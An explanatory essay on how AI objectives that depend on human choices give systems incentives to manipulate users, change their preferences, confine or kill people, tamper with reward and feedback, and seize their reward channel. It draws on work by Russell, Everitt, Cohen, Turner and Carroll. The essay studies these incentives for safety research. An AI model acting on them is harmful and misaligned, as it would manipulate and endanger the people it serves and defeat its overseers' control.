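# How AI objectives that depend on human choices create incentives to control people's lives, desires and options

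## Objectives that refer to human choices, and when they create an incentive

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its training or planning is designed to increase. In many systems the objective is human-dependent, meaning that it depends on what people want, choose, approve or report. For example, a video service trains its recommender on watch time, a company trains its chatbot on users' ratings, and several proposals for very capable AI would have the machine do whatever people prefer.

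People are also part of the world that such a system acts on. A recommender that shows someone political videos for a month may change that person's tastes, and its score then depends on the new tastes. A system can therefore do well on a human-dependent objective either by serving people as they are or by making them easier to satisfy. Researchers have written about the second possibility since at least 2012, mostly using decision theory and causal modelling.

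### Why designers make objectives refer to people

Designers could instead write the goals down. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the behaviour with the best expected result. This works in closed worlds such as chess, but Russell argues that elsewhere designers have very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly. He also argues that a capable machine with a fixed but faulty objective would still take steps to secure it, including acquiring resources and defending itself against interference. One of his examples is a program that recommends medical treatments. A good recommendation depends on the preferences of the patient, the relatives, the doctors, the insurers and the taxpayers, and nobody knows these at the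 outset in a given case.

Bill Hibbard came to a similar view in his 2012 conference paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, citing a survey of the psychological literature which concluded that people cannot accurately write down their own values. He compared the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs built on linguists' rules, and proposed that machines learn human values statistically too.

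In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell set out three principles for replacing the standard model. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

A machine's uncertainty about its objective has an effect only if the machine can learn more. If it could never get further evidence about people, it might as well average over all the objectives it considers possible and pursue that average as a fixed objective. When it can still get evidence, this shortcut fails, and the machine has a reason to watch, ask and wait. It then learns its objective from human behaviour, which it can also affect.

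### Desires, choices, approvals and reports

"What people want" can mean several things. Desires are what a person actually wants, whether or not anyone observes it. Russell's first principle refers to desires. Choices are things a person does, such as clicking, buying or watching to the end. Approvals are judgments of something the system did, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer. Reports are a person's statements about their own life or state of mind. Hibbard's proposed agent relies on reports, because it would query a model of each person for a rating of that person's recent experience from 0 to 1.

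These quantities can change independently. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe a recommender that draws users into a long video series and benefits from the sunk cost fallacy, the reluctance to abandon something that has already taken up one's time. Users choose to watch more often without wanting to watch more. Similarly, a person may approve of a flattering answer that has served them badly, and a person who has come to expect little may report being content.

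Designers mostly care about what people want, but a system can't measure desires directly. It has to count clicks, ratings or answers and treat them as evidence. The system can therefore improve its results by changing either what a person wants or how those wants turn into clicks and ratings.

### Agents, rewards and assistance games

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, whether or not it acts on someone's behalf. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

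A reward function gives a number to each step or outcome, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total becomes

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the agent counts, and it is decisive in whether the agent has an incentive to influence people. As Carroll and colleagues observe, a recommender cannot make anyone addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could shift a user a little with each recommendation and get more engagement later. With a horizon of one step, the system gets no reward for changing a user in a way that only increases engagement later.

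When nobody can write the reward function, a system can infer one from people's behaviour, answers or ratings. This is called reward learning. The assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a mathematical model of reward learning based on Russell's principles. In its simplest form, a person and a robot share a payoff function that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible payoff functions and revises it as the two interact. The robot's presence changes the person's behaviour, for instance when the person tries to teach it. Russell reports that, under certain assumptions about the starting distribution, such a robot has non-negative value to the person, and that a robot uncertain about the person's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let the person switch it off.

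In the basic game, the payoff function is fixed and the robot has to discover it, but real preferences change. Russell lists this among the open problems of his own approach, including the practical problem of making sure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its utility (the score it maximises) and circles for everything else of interest. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing can affect another.

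Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply the diagrams to a recommender that chooses posts in order to get clicks. The user arrives with some original opinions. The system has a model of those opinions, and the model informs its choice of posts. The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks in turn:

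posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The designers want the first effect but would rather the system did not use the second. The concept of an instrumental control incentive captures this difference. Informally, an agent has such an incentive over a variable if its utility would change were that variable to respond as though the agent had made a different decision, with everything else left alone.

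Formally, take a decision D, a variable X and the utility U. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy and so expects a utility of E[U]. Now pick some alternative decision d and work out the value that X would have had under it, written X_d. Put that value in place of X, keep the agent's real decision for every other purpose, and compute the expected utility again. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

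E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take as given what the agent knows when it decides. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier version of the same work, spell out that a single alternative d in a single situation is enough.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The recommender can show a calm user either a series of inflammatory posts, which leaves the user agitated, or a series of neutral posts, which leaves the user calm. The upper rows give the click rate for each combination of posts and mood, under three assumptions about users.

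| | Agitation raises clicks | Mood has no effect | Calm raises clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory posts, agitated user | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Inflammatory posts, calm user | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Neutral posts, calm user | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Neutral posts, agitated user | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Optimal series | inflammatory | inflammatory | neutral |
| Click rate of the optimal series | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
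| Same posts, with the mood the other series would have caused | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Instrumental control incentive on the user's mood | yes | no | yes |

When agitation raises clicks, the inflammatory series outscores the neutral one only because it agitates the user. If the user stayed calm, it would score 0.3, less than the neutral series. When mood has no effect on clicks, the recommender still picks the inflammatory posts and the user still ends up agitated, but the agitation adds nothing to the score, so the definition excludes it as a side effect. When calm raises clicks, the incentive is present even though the best policy leaves the user's mood unchanged. The definition requires only that the two expectations differ, so it covers incentives to preserve a state of mind as well as to change one, whether or not the influence is harmful.

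Nobody has such numbers before building a system, so Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that uses only the diagram's arrows. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to X and on to the utility. In the recommender diagram, the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path. The original opinions do not, because the choice of posts cannot change them.

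A diagram "admits" an incentive if some assignment of numbers to it would produce the incentive. Other assignments to the same arrows may not, as the column where mood has no effect shows. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can establish that a reason to influence something is absent, but never that it is present. Designers can still use the test to rule out an incentive. If they cut every path through the user's opinions, for instance by rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones, no assignment of numbers would produce the incentive.

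The newer definition requires both halves of the path, so a variable must be useful to control and the agent's decision must be able to affect it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) required only that the agent would gain by controlling the variable. Carey and colleagues point out that under this earlier definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no means of doing so.

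This method depends on drawing the right diagram, and *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) shows how easily a modeller can leave out the user's interests. Two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The user's unrecorded interests affect the next click, and past recommendations can affect those interests. A diagram containing only the recorded data would omit the path through the user's interests, even though it exists. The method also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person's beliefs, preferences and surroundings can always be separated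 into distinct nodes.

### Having an incentive, acting on it and intending it

An instrumental control incentive is a property of an objective and an environment, and a given system may not act on it. The definition requires that the decision can affect the variable, but not that the agent has the skill to use that influence. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, and on the assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fall short because it has too little data, too little training or low capacity, or because its learning process gets stuck on a mediocre policy.

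Often it is the training process that responds to the incentive. Kenton and colleagues note that most policies learned by trial and error are frozen after training and would not adapt if their actions began to have different effects. Retraining would then produce a different policy, so by their test the agent is generally the training process rather than the finished policy. A deployed recommender can therefore follow a strategy that meets its objective by changing its users, without computing anything about those changes at the time.

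To tell whether a system acts on the incentive, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing the policy it learned with the one the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies recommend different things in any state, the system exploits its influence. With the invented numbers, and with mood in place of preferences, the comparison detects exploitation only in the case where agitation raises clicks. There the recommender would have switched to neutral posts if users had stayed calm whatever it showed them. In the case where calm raises clicks, the recommender still has an incentive to influence the user's mood, but it shows the same posts either way. The comparison is difficult in practice because nobody can retrain a system in a world where people do not change, except in a simulation.

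Intent is a still stricter condition. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, and they say they are making no claim about its inner life or moral status. Researchers have proposed formal criteria for intent, for example that the system had alternatives, foresaw the result and stood to benefit from it. Checking them usually requires access to the system's model of the world, which in a language model is implicit and hard to extract.

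Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. Language models trained to imitate internet text seem to pick up manipulative ways of writing because people write that way. Examining only the objective would not reveal this, so Carroll and colleagues want the whole training set-up examined, including the data.

### Influencing people and tampering with rewards

Reward tampering is a related problem in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to maximise its score directly. If the reward function comes from human feedback, the agent might interfere with the feedback, which Everitt and colleagues call feedback tampering. They include influence on social media users in this category, so if recommenders alter users'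 emotional state to get more likes, when their task was to serve useful content, present-day systems already tamper with their reward process.

Kasirzadeh and Evans reject that classification. A recommender's reward function is an explicit formula that turns clicks or likes into numbers, and it stays the same whatever happens to the user. The user is part of the environment, and the system alters how that environment responds to its next recommendation. They therefore regard "user tampering" as a separate problem.

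Influencing a person is distinct from tampering with the reward function when a recommender is rewarded for clicks. The two problems overlap in a system that learns its reward function from a person's ratings, because changing the person's judgement also changes the function. The distinction matters in practice because several remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the hidden quantity the agent is trying to learn has no effect on the next state of the world. A user's hidden interests affect the next click, so this assumption fails for a recommender that learns from clicks.

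### Early statements of the problem

Hibbard's 2012 paper contains a precise early version of this problem. His agent would try to raise the average of people's valuations of their own lives. It would score a possible future by asking its model of each person in that future how good their recent experience had been. Each life would therefore be judged by the person as they would be in that future, after the agent had had a chance to change their values. Hibbard saw that the agent "will be motivated to modify the utility functions" of each human to make them easier to maximise, and that averaging over whoever is alive at the time would motivate it to create new people who are easy to please. He proposed having people's present selves do the judging and counting only the people who exist when the agent starts.

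In a few undated sentences in *User manipulation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a broader claim. He holds that if achieving any goal of an artificial general intelligence involves its programmers or users, the system has by default an instrumental incentive to "optimize" those people. The goal need not mention them. For example, a system that seeks to improve itself benefits if its programmers do not interfere. His other example is closer to a human-dependent objective. A system built to follow users' instructions will forecast more success in futures where the instructions are easier. Both examples fit the path test, since in each a route to the goal runs through a person. A human-dependent objective always involves some such dependence on people, while other goals may not.

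Russell brought the problem to a wide readership using the example of social media. In his essay he says that algorithms which maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people to make their clicking more predictable, and he suggests that this may contribute to polarisation. He supports this by citing a magazine article he co-wrote, so the passage is better read as a prediction from the objective than as a finding about deployed recommenders. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) approves of Russell's warning in *Human Compatible* against using AI to engineer human preferences. Hibbard also asks how people today would value futures in which their own values have changed, a question neither text settles.

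Any objective of this kind depends on which people exist, what they want, what the agent believes they want, and which options they can choose from. The agent's actions can affect all four.

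## Reasons to keep people alive, to confine them or to let them die

An objective that adds up people's satisfied wants needs a rule for how to count people who die, are born or change what they want. A designer may choose this rule without noticing, for instance by dividing the total by the number of people alive. If the agent can affect who is alive, the rule determines whether the agent gains by protecting people, creating more of them or letting some die.

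### Three ways to count satisfied wants

In this invented example, all wants are equally important. Person A has ten wants, nine of them satisfied, and Person B has ten wants, two of them satisfied. An agent can leave both alone, end B's life, or create a third person who is as well off as A. The score counts only people alive at the time of scoring.

| Counting rule | Leave both alone | End B's life | Add a third person like A | Nobody left |
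|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total satisfied wants | 11 | 9 | 20 | 0 |
| Average share of wants satisfied | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.67 | undefined |
| Minus the number of frustrated wants | −9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

The total is highest when the agent creates someone, the average is highest when it ends B's life, and the number of frustrated wants is lowest when nobody is left alive.

The pattern holds for other numbers too. Suppose a person has w wants, of which s are satisfied. The person's death lowers the total number of satisfied wants by s, so an agent maximizing that total never gains from the death. The death raises the average share of wants satisfied whenever s/w is below the average for everyone else, and an agent maximizing that average could keep raising it through further deaths until only the best-satisfied people remained. The death reduces the number of frustrated wants by w − s, so an agent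 minimizing that number gains from the death of anyone with at least one frustrated want. That agent would also gain by ending A's life.

Subtracting frustrated wants from satisfied ones doesn't protect B, because the balance is 2 if the agent leaves both people alone and 8 if it ends B's life. The average is also undefined when nobody is alive, since it is then zero divided by zero. If a programmer avoids the error by returning 1, extinction gets a perfect score.

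If the agent instead satisfied all eight of B's frustrated wants, the total would be 19, the average 0.95 and the count of frustrated wants −1, which is at least as good as ending B's life by every rule in the table. The danger is that the agent may kill B when helping is harder than killing, or when it can't satisfy some of the wants. If it could satisfy only seven of the eight, the average would be 0.90, the same as if B were dead, and the count of frustrated wants would be −2, which is worse.

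Maximizing the total gives an AI a reason to keep B alive only while there is enough food and space for everyone. If there were only enough food or space for two people, replacing B with someone like A would raise the total from 11 to 18.

### Preferences as debits

Philosophers discussed the replacement problem well before anyone applied it to machines. In 1980 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised it against Peter Singer's preference utilitarianism, which judges an act by how well it satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's wish to live, new preferences created to replace the old ones can't outweigh it too. Singer replied in the New York Review of Books that creating a preference and then satisfying it gains nothing. He compared an unsatisfied preference to a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference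 to cancelling that debit.

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige defended a general version of this idea, which he called antifrustrationism, in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). He holds that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good, while a frustrated preference is bad. He writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

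This resembles the bottom row of the table, but Fehige judges a whole world by all the preferences it contains. If someone kills B, the world still contains B's wish to live, which is now frustrated. The table counts only the wants of people who are alive, so B's death removes B's eight frustrated wants from the count and the wish to live isn't counted either. A programmer could write either version and describe it as minimising frustration. The version that keeps counting dead people's wants does penalise the agent for killing, but it could still favour an early death for B if B would otherwise form many more frustrated wants than the death would frustrate.

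Antifrustrationism is harder to accept when applied to births. A life with nine in ten wants satisfied seems good, but under this view adding it makes the world worse by one frustrated want, and an empty world is at least as good as any other. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight critiques of the view and considers those by Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug the most interesting. One argument for the view is that a rule that gives credit for new satisfied wants can justify implanting easily satisfied wants in people against their will. Antifrustrationism gives no such credit, so the new wants cannot compensate for overriding the old ones.

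A less severe position treats the creation of a good life as neutral. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) attributes this view to Melinda Roberts and Jan Narveson, who hold that making existing people happy improves the world but creating new happy people does not. Many who agree still think that adding an utterly miserable life makes the world worse. An agent built on this asymmetry would have no reason to create or prevent a third person like A. Derek Parfit and John Broome, among others, have argued that such views lead to paradoxes.

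These philosophers ask which worlds are better, and they treat a theory's unwelcome implications as evidence against it. A machine that maximised one of these counts would act on those implications.

### Scoring by the wants that people start with

In the table, the agent gains from killing and creating people only because it can change whose wants are counted. Suppose instead that the designers list A's and B's twenty wants at the start and keep them on the list whatever happens. Each person's list includes the wish to go on living, which is currently satisfied. B's other satisfied want may or may not stay satisfied after B dies. A wish for one's daughter to finish school can still come true after one's death, but a wish to swim every morning cannot.

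| Counting rule | Leave both alone | End B's life | Add a third person like A | Nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied starting wants | 11 | 9 or 10 | 11 | 0 to 9 |
| Average share of starting wants satisfied | 0.55 | 0.45 or 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 to 0.45 |
| Minus the number of frustrated starting wants | −9 | −11 or −10 | −9 | −20 to −11 |

The three rules now rank the options in the same order. The list has twenty wants, ten for each person, so the number frustrated is always twenty minus the number satisfied, and the average share satisfied is the number satisfied divided by twenty. Ending B's life lowers every score, and creating a third person changes none of them. Hibbard's proposal to count only existing people, using their present judgments, has the same effect.

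The protection is limited, because B's wish to live is one want among many. If B's death let the agent satisfy three wants of other people on the list, the death would raise the score. A designer could give the wish to live more weight, but would then have to choose how much. If B did not wish to live, the agent would have even less reason to keep B alive. People born after the list was made affect the score only to the extent that someone on the list cares about them. The agent would also keep pursuing the wants A and B had when the list was made, which they may outgrow.

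### Wants that people would have after reflection

Some designers, such as Yudkowsky in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, would rather base an AI's objective on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer than on what they want now. This avoids holding people to their present mistakes, but it also means that their present wish to live no longer protects them, because an idealised version of a person may not share that wish.

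A person can have a reason for each change to his values and still end up with values he would have rejected at the start. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this in 2013 with a thought experiment about his own values. He wants to be more altruistic, becomes so, and comes to care about animals. A later version of him sees no reason to favour humans over other sentient creatures. Later versions extend their concern to all living things and finally to everything that exists, including rocks. The last version is troubled that living things prey on one another and damage valuable objects, so he decides to destroy all life and keep what remains in stasis.

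*The proposal to add a last judge to an AI* describes a similar case in which a person's extrapolated values approve the launch of an AI whose goal is to hurt that person. It points out that there are a very large number of ways to map a person to another mind. Extrapolation is one of them, and calling it "extrapolation" doesn't ensure that the resulting mind cares about the original person.

The two thought experiments show that a careful procedure could end this way, not that it would. Designers would therefore need some reason to think theirs would not. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) questions whether reflection has a well-defined result at all. He asks whether a person given infinite time to think would go mad, and what fraction of people would reach true beliefs through ideal reflection.

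### What the objective counts as a human

All of these rules also need a definition of a person. If the definition includes computer simulations of people, an agent can raise its score by running them. In the first example, a thousand simulations of A would raise the total from 11 to 9,011 and the average from 0.55 to about 0.90. B's eight frustrated wants would remain but would barely affect the average. Excluding simulations removes this incentive, but the objective would then count anyone who chose to continue life as a simulation as dead.

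Copies raise a similar difficulty. If each copy of A counts separately, an AI can easily add satisfied wants by making more copies. If all the copies count as one person, the AI can destroy any of them without lowering the total, as long as one remains.

The definition can also give the agent a reason to change people so that they no longer count. Suppose it includes only beings that can reason and remember. An agent that maximises the average could then get the same 0.90 by injuring B's brain as by killing B. If an altered B still counts, the agent may instead gain by turning B into someone who is easy to satisfy. Even a definition that correctly classifies everyone alive today can fail in either way, because the agent gains most by creating new cases.

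An objective can also fail to require people because it measures something that usually accompanies them. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI trained to make humans smile, which might acquire a utility function that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Every smile in its training belonged to a human, so the training never distinguished making humans smile from producing smiles.

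Pleasure can be separated from the rest of a person's life in the same way. In 1954 Olds and Milner put electrodes into rats' brains to stimulate the pleasure centre directly, an experiment that Everitt and colleagues use as an analogy for tampering with a reward function. Byrnes says that an advanced AI whose only goal is for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or might kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Such an AI would keep people alive only because they can feel pleasure, and could replace them with something that does so more efficiently.

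Byrnes, who researches AI with motives loosely modelled on human ones, would add a second motive, closer to pride and respect for other people's preferences and social norms. He worries that an agent that wanted hedonium but also wanted to follow norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted hedonium. He says he isn't sure, and the argument depends on his view that the desire for an outcome would eventually override the looser desire to behave well.

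### A person as the source of approval

An agent may depend on a person without counting that person's wants at all. Suppose it receives a reward each day that someone presses an approval button. It then has a reason to keep that person alive and pressing, though not to keep them free or content. (An agent may also need people alive for what it can learn from them, but that reason depends on what it still has to find out.)

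An invented example shows when an agent gains by confining a person. A free person presses the button with a probability of 0.99 each day, and the first missed day ends the rewards for good, so the agent can expect 99 rewards. Locking the person in a room raises the daily probability to 0.999 and the expected number of rewards to 999. A device that presses the button by itself works with a daily probability of 0.9999, for an expected 9,999 rewards. Suppose the agent loses one day's reward while setting up either measure. An agent with a horizon of one day then leaves the person free, because that day's reward is the only one it counts. An agent with a long horizon confines the person if no device is available. Once it has the device, it no longer needs the person, who becomes a risk because they might unplug the device.

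Tampering with feedback may take even less effort. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that realizes it can design its own update and replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. They add that people can easily see how this would increase reward, so there is no reason in principle why an advanced learning system couldn't too.

### The argument that advanced agents would take over their reward

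Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would seize control of its reward and that people would die as a result. Cohen explains the paper's six assumptions in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

The main example is a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. Because the box is always right, any failure must come from how the number reaches the agent, not from the designers picking a bad measure.

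Cohen first assumes that the agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person could. He thinks difficult work requires this ability. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to spend the early attempts finding out what earns points. In the box example, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The reward may equal the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera.

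The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes judging when information is worth the reward given up to get it. A test is pointless if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only five rewards remain, but it is worth making if both are plausible, the future is long and the test sacrifices little reward. Cohen lists rational planning as an assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it. He expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it.

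A third assumption is that the agent does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the theory about the box. Cohen gives chess as an exception. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates a game and could be interfered with. An agent that works in the wider world already has to understand computers and cameras, so the theory about the camera adds little complexity. In a forum comment, Cohen says that the intended theory, about the box, may even be quite a bit more plausible than the one about the camera. If the agent would lose little by running the test and has a long horizon, it would still try tampering just in case.

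The fourth assumption is that the agent can run this test without giving up much. In this example, the agent could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, so the agent would drop the theory about the box and maximise the number that the camera records.

The last two assumptions are that some course of action open to the agent would let it secure the camera for good, and that an advanced agent can beat weaker opponents in a contest that can be won. In an article carried by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that more energy can always reduce the remaining risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans will damage the camera. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, including the energy they need to grow food.

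The same reasoning applies when a person uses a keyboard to report how satisfied they are. While the agent believes that its reward depends on the person's real satisfaction, it has some reason for restraint because, as Cohen notes, the person might not be satisfied if the agent took over the world. If it finds that only the typed number matters, it loses that reason. It can then enter the number itself, and the person becomes one of the things that might interrupt its reward.

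### Objections to the argument

One of Cohen's interviewers suggests teaching the agent that tampering doesn't count, by covering the camera during training and marking the resulting rewards as false. Cohen answers that the agent would have to learn about the marking through some signal, such as a button, so the theory about the camera would only need an extra clause, "as long as nobody has pressed the button". Repeated additions might make that theory so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like researchers to examine this.

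Other advanced agents might act as guards. Cohen replies that guards that also maximise reward would have no reason to refuse a deal that gave every agent its maximum reward forever. This reply applies only to guards that satisfy the same assumptions.

Taking over the world is also very hard, as Cohen's interviewer observes, and large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen accepts that an agent that couldn't take over would do badly by tampering, because people would switch it off. This makes the argument difficult to test, because it is consistent with weak agents behaving well. Good behaviour by present systems is therefore little evidence of whether the assumptions will hold later.

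The argument also does not apply to some classes of system. An agent with a short enough horizon has no time to make up for what it loses by experimenting. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction either.

Alex Turner disputes the premise that trained agents pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he describes reward as something that reinforces whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen the robot's habits of recognising and collecting rubbish. When the robot later understands what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it, because it has not been acting for the sake of button presses. Selecting agents for high reward does not guarantee that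 they will value reward. Evolution similarly selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about doing so.

Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks must treat some observation, such as the score in a new game, as evidence of its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. He also doubts that an agent could obtain far more reward than any human without trying to. He describes an agent that "just wants to win" at chess as having an enormous bias towards the intended theory, and designers would need grounds for expecting that bias elsewhere.

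Turner and Cohen are partly discussing different kinds of AI system. In a later note, Turner limits his essay's argument to methods that adjust a policy directly after each reward, without a model of the world. He concedes that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a perfect reward maximiser, would kill people and then maximise its reward for ever, but he considers this irrelevant to practice. Cohen's conclusion is therefore strongest for systems that explicitly plan to maximise a reward signal. Whether it holds for a trained neural network depends on what the training has reinforced, which neither argument can establish in advance.

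Recent language models tend to exploit flaws in their tests. In a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking*, Turner says he almost took this as evidence against his view, then decided it was a different phenomenon. A model that meets the literal wording of a badly written task is gaming the specification, and it may do so without valuing reward.

Turner's essay also includes a remark by Quintin Pope that makes it less reassuring. Pope expects that an AI which did not care about reward would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values.

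## Changing what people want, and the problem of which preferences to count

An agent can keep everyone alive and still raise its score by changing what they want. Whoever designs a human-dependent objective therefore has to decide whether to count a person's preferences from before a change, from after it, or some combination of the two.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) begin with a woman who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't clear which request the assistant should follow. They then suppose that training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and that it learned to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat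 well. She ends up eating badly without guilt. She now approves of what the assistant did, though it might have horrified her at the start.

### Preferences change without AI too

Preferences can change without any interference from a machine, so designers can't avoid the problem by assuming they are otherwise stable. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence of this from psychology and economics. People who plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to the immediate one as the moment of choice approaches. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more, especially if their first preference was weak. They also view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even if the two figures are equivalent, so asking people what they want can affect their answer.

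If someone stops wanting a medicine after learning about its side effects, an assistant can aim for what that person would want if better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this doesn't work when a person's values drift or when the person deliberately adopts new ones. In those cases, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so more information wouldn't show which to serve.

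### A decision process with changing reward functions

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of states of the world, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

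The person is in some cognitive state θ, which covers everything internal that affects how they evaluate the agent's behaviour, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule,

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

gives the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.

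Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in some other cognitive state. For example, a sober person can have firm views about how friends should treat him when he is drunk. If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the designer can choose it. Otherwise, the paper calls the problem normatively ambiguous. The designer must then choose a rule for scoring whole histories, which amounts to deciding whose evaluation counts.

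In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing the content puts him in an "influenced" state at the next step, while doing nothing leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The rewards for doing nothing come from a mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix.

| The agent's action | Score from natural Bob | Score from influenced Bob |
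|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, whereas Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped being one.

Suppose the agent maximises what the paper calls real-time reward, in which Bob scores each step according to his cognitive state at that step. He starts in his natural state, so he scores the first piece of content −100. That piece changes his state, so he scores every later piece +100. He scores doing nothing +10 at every step.

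| Horizon | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

Influencing Bob benefits the agent from the third step on. The agent turns him into a conspiracy theorist even though he objected at the start, and its objective allows this. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise total engagement over many steps have a similar objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

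### Influence compared with doing nothing

To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. The paper uses an inaction baseline, which is the way the person's cognitive state would have evolved had the system always done nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the possible sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, compared with this baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy π* does so:

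P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction),

where H is the horizon.

This differs from an instrumental control incentive, which exists only if the agent's utility depends on how its decision affects the person. In the earlier example of a recommender choosing between inflammatory and neutral posts, suppose the user would stay calm without recommendations. If agitation raises clicks, the recommender has both incentives. If mood doesn't affect clicks, the best policy still agitates the user as a side effect, so the recommender has only an influence incentive. If calm raises clicks, the recommender benefits from keeping the user calm, but the user would have been calm anyway, so it has only an instrumental control incentive.

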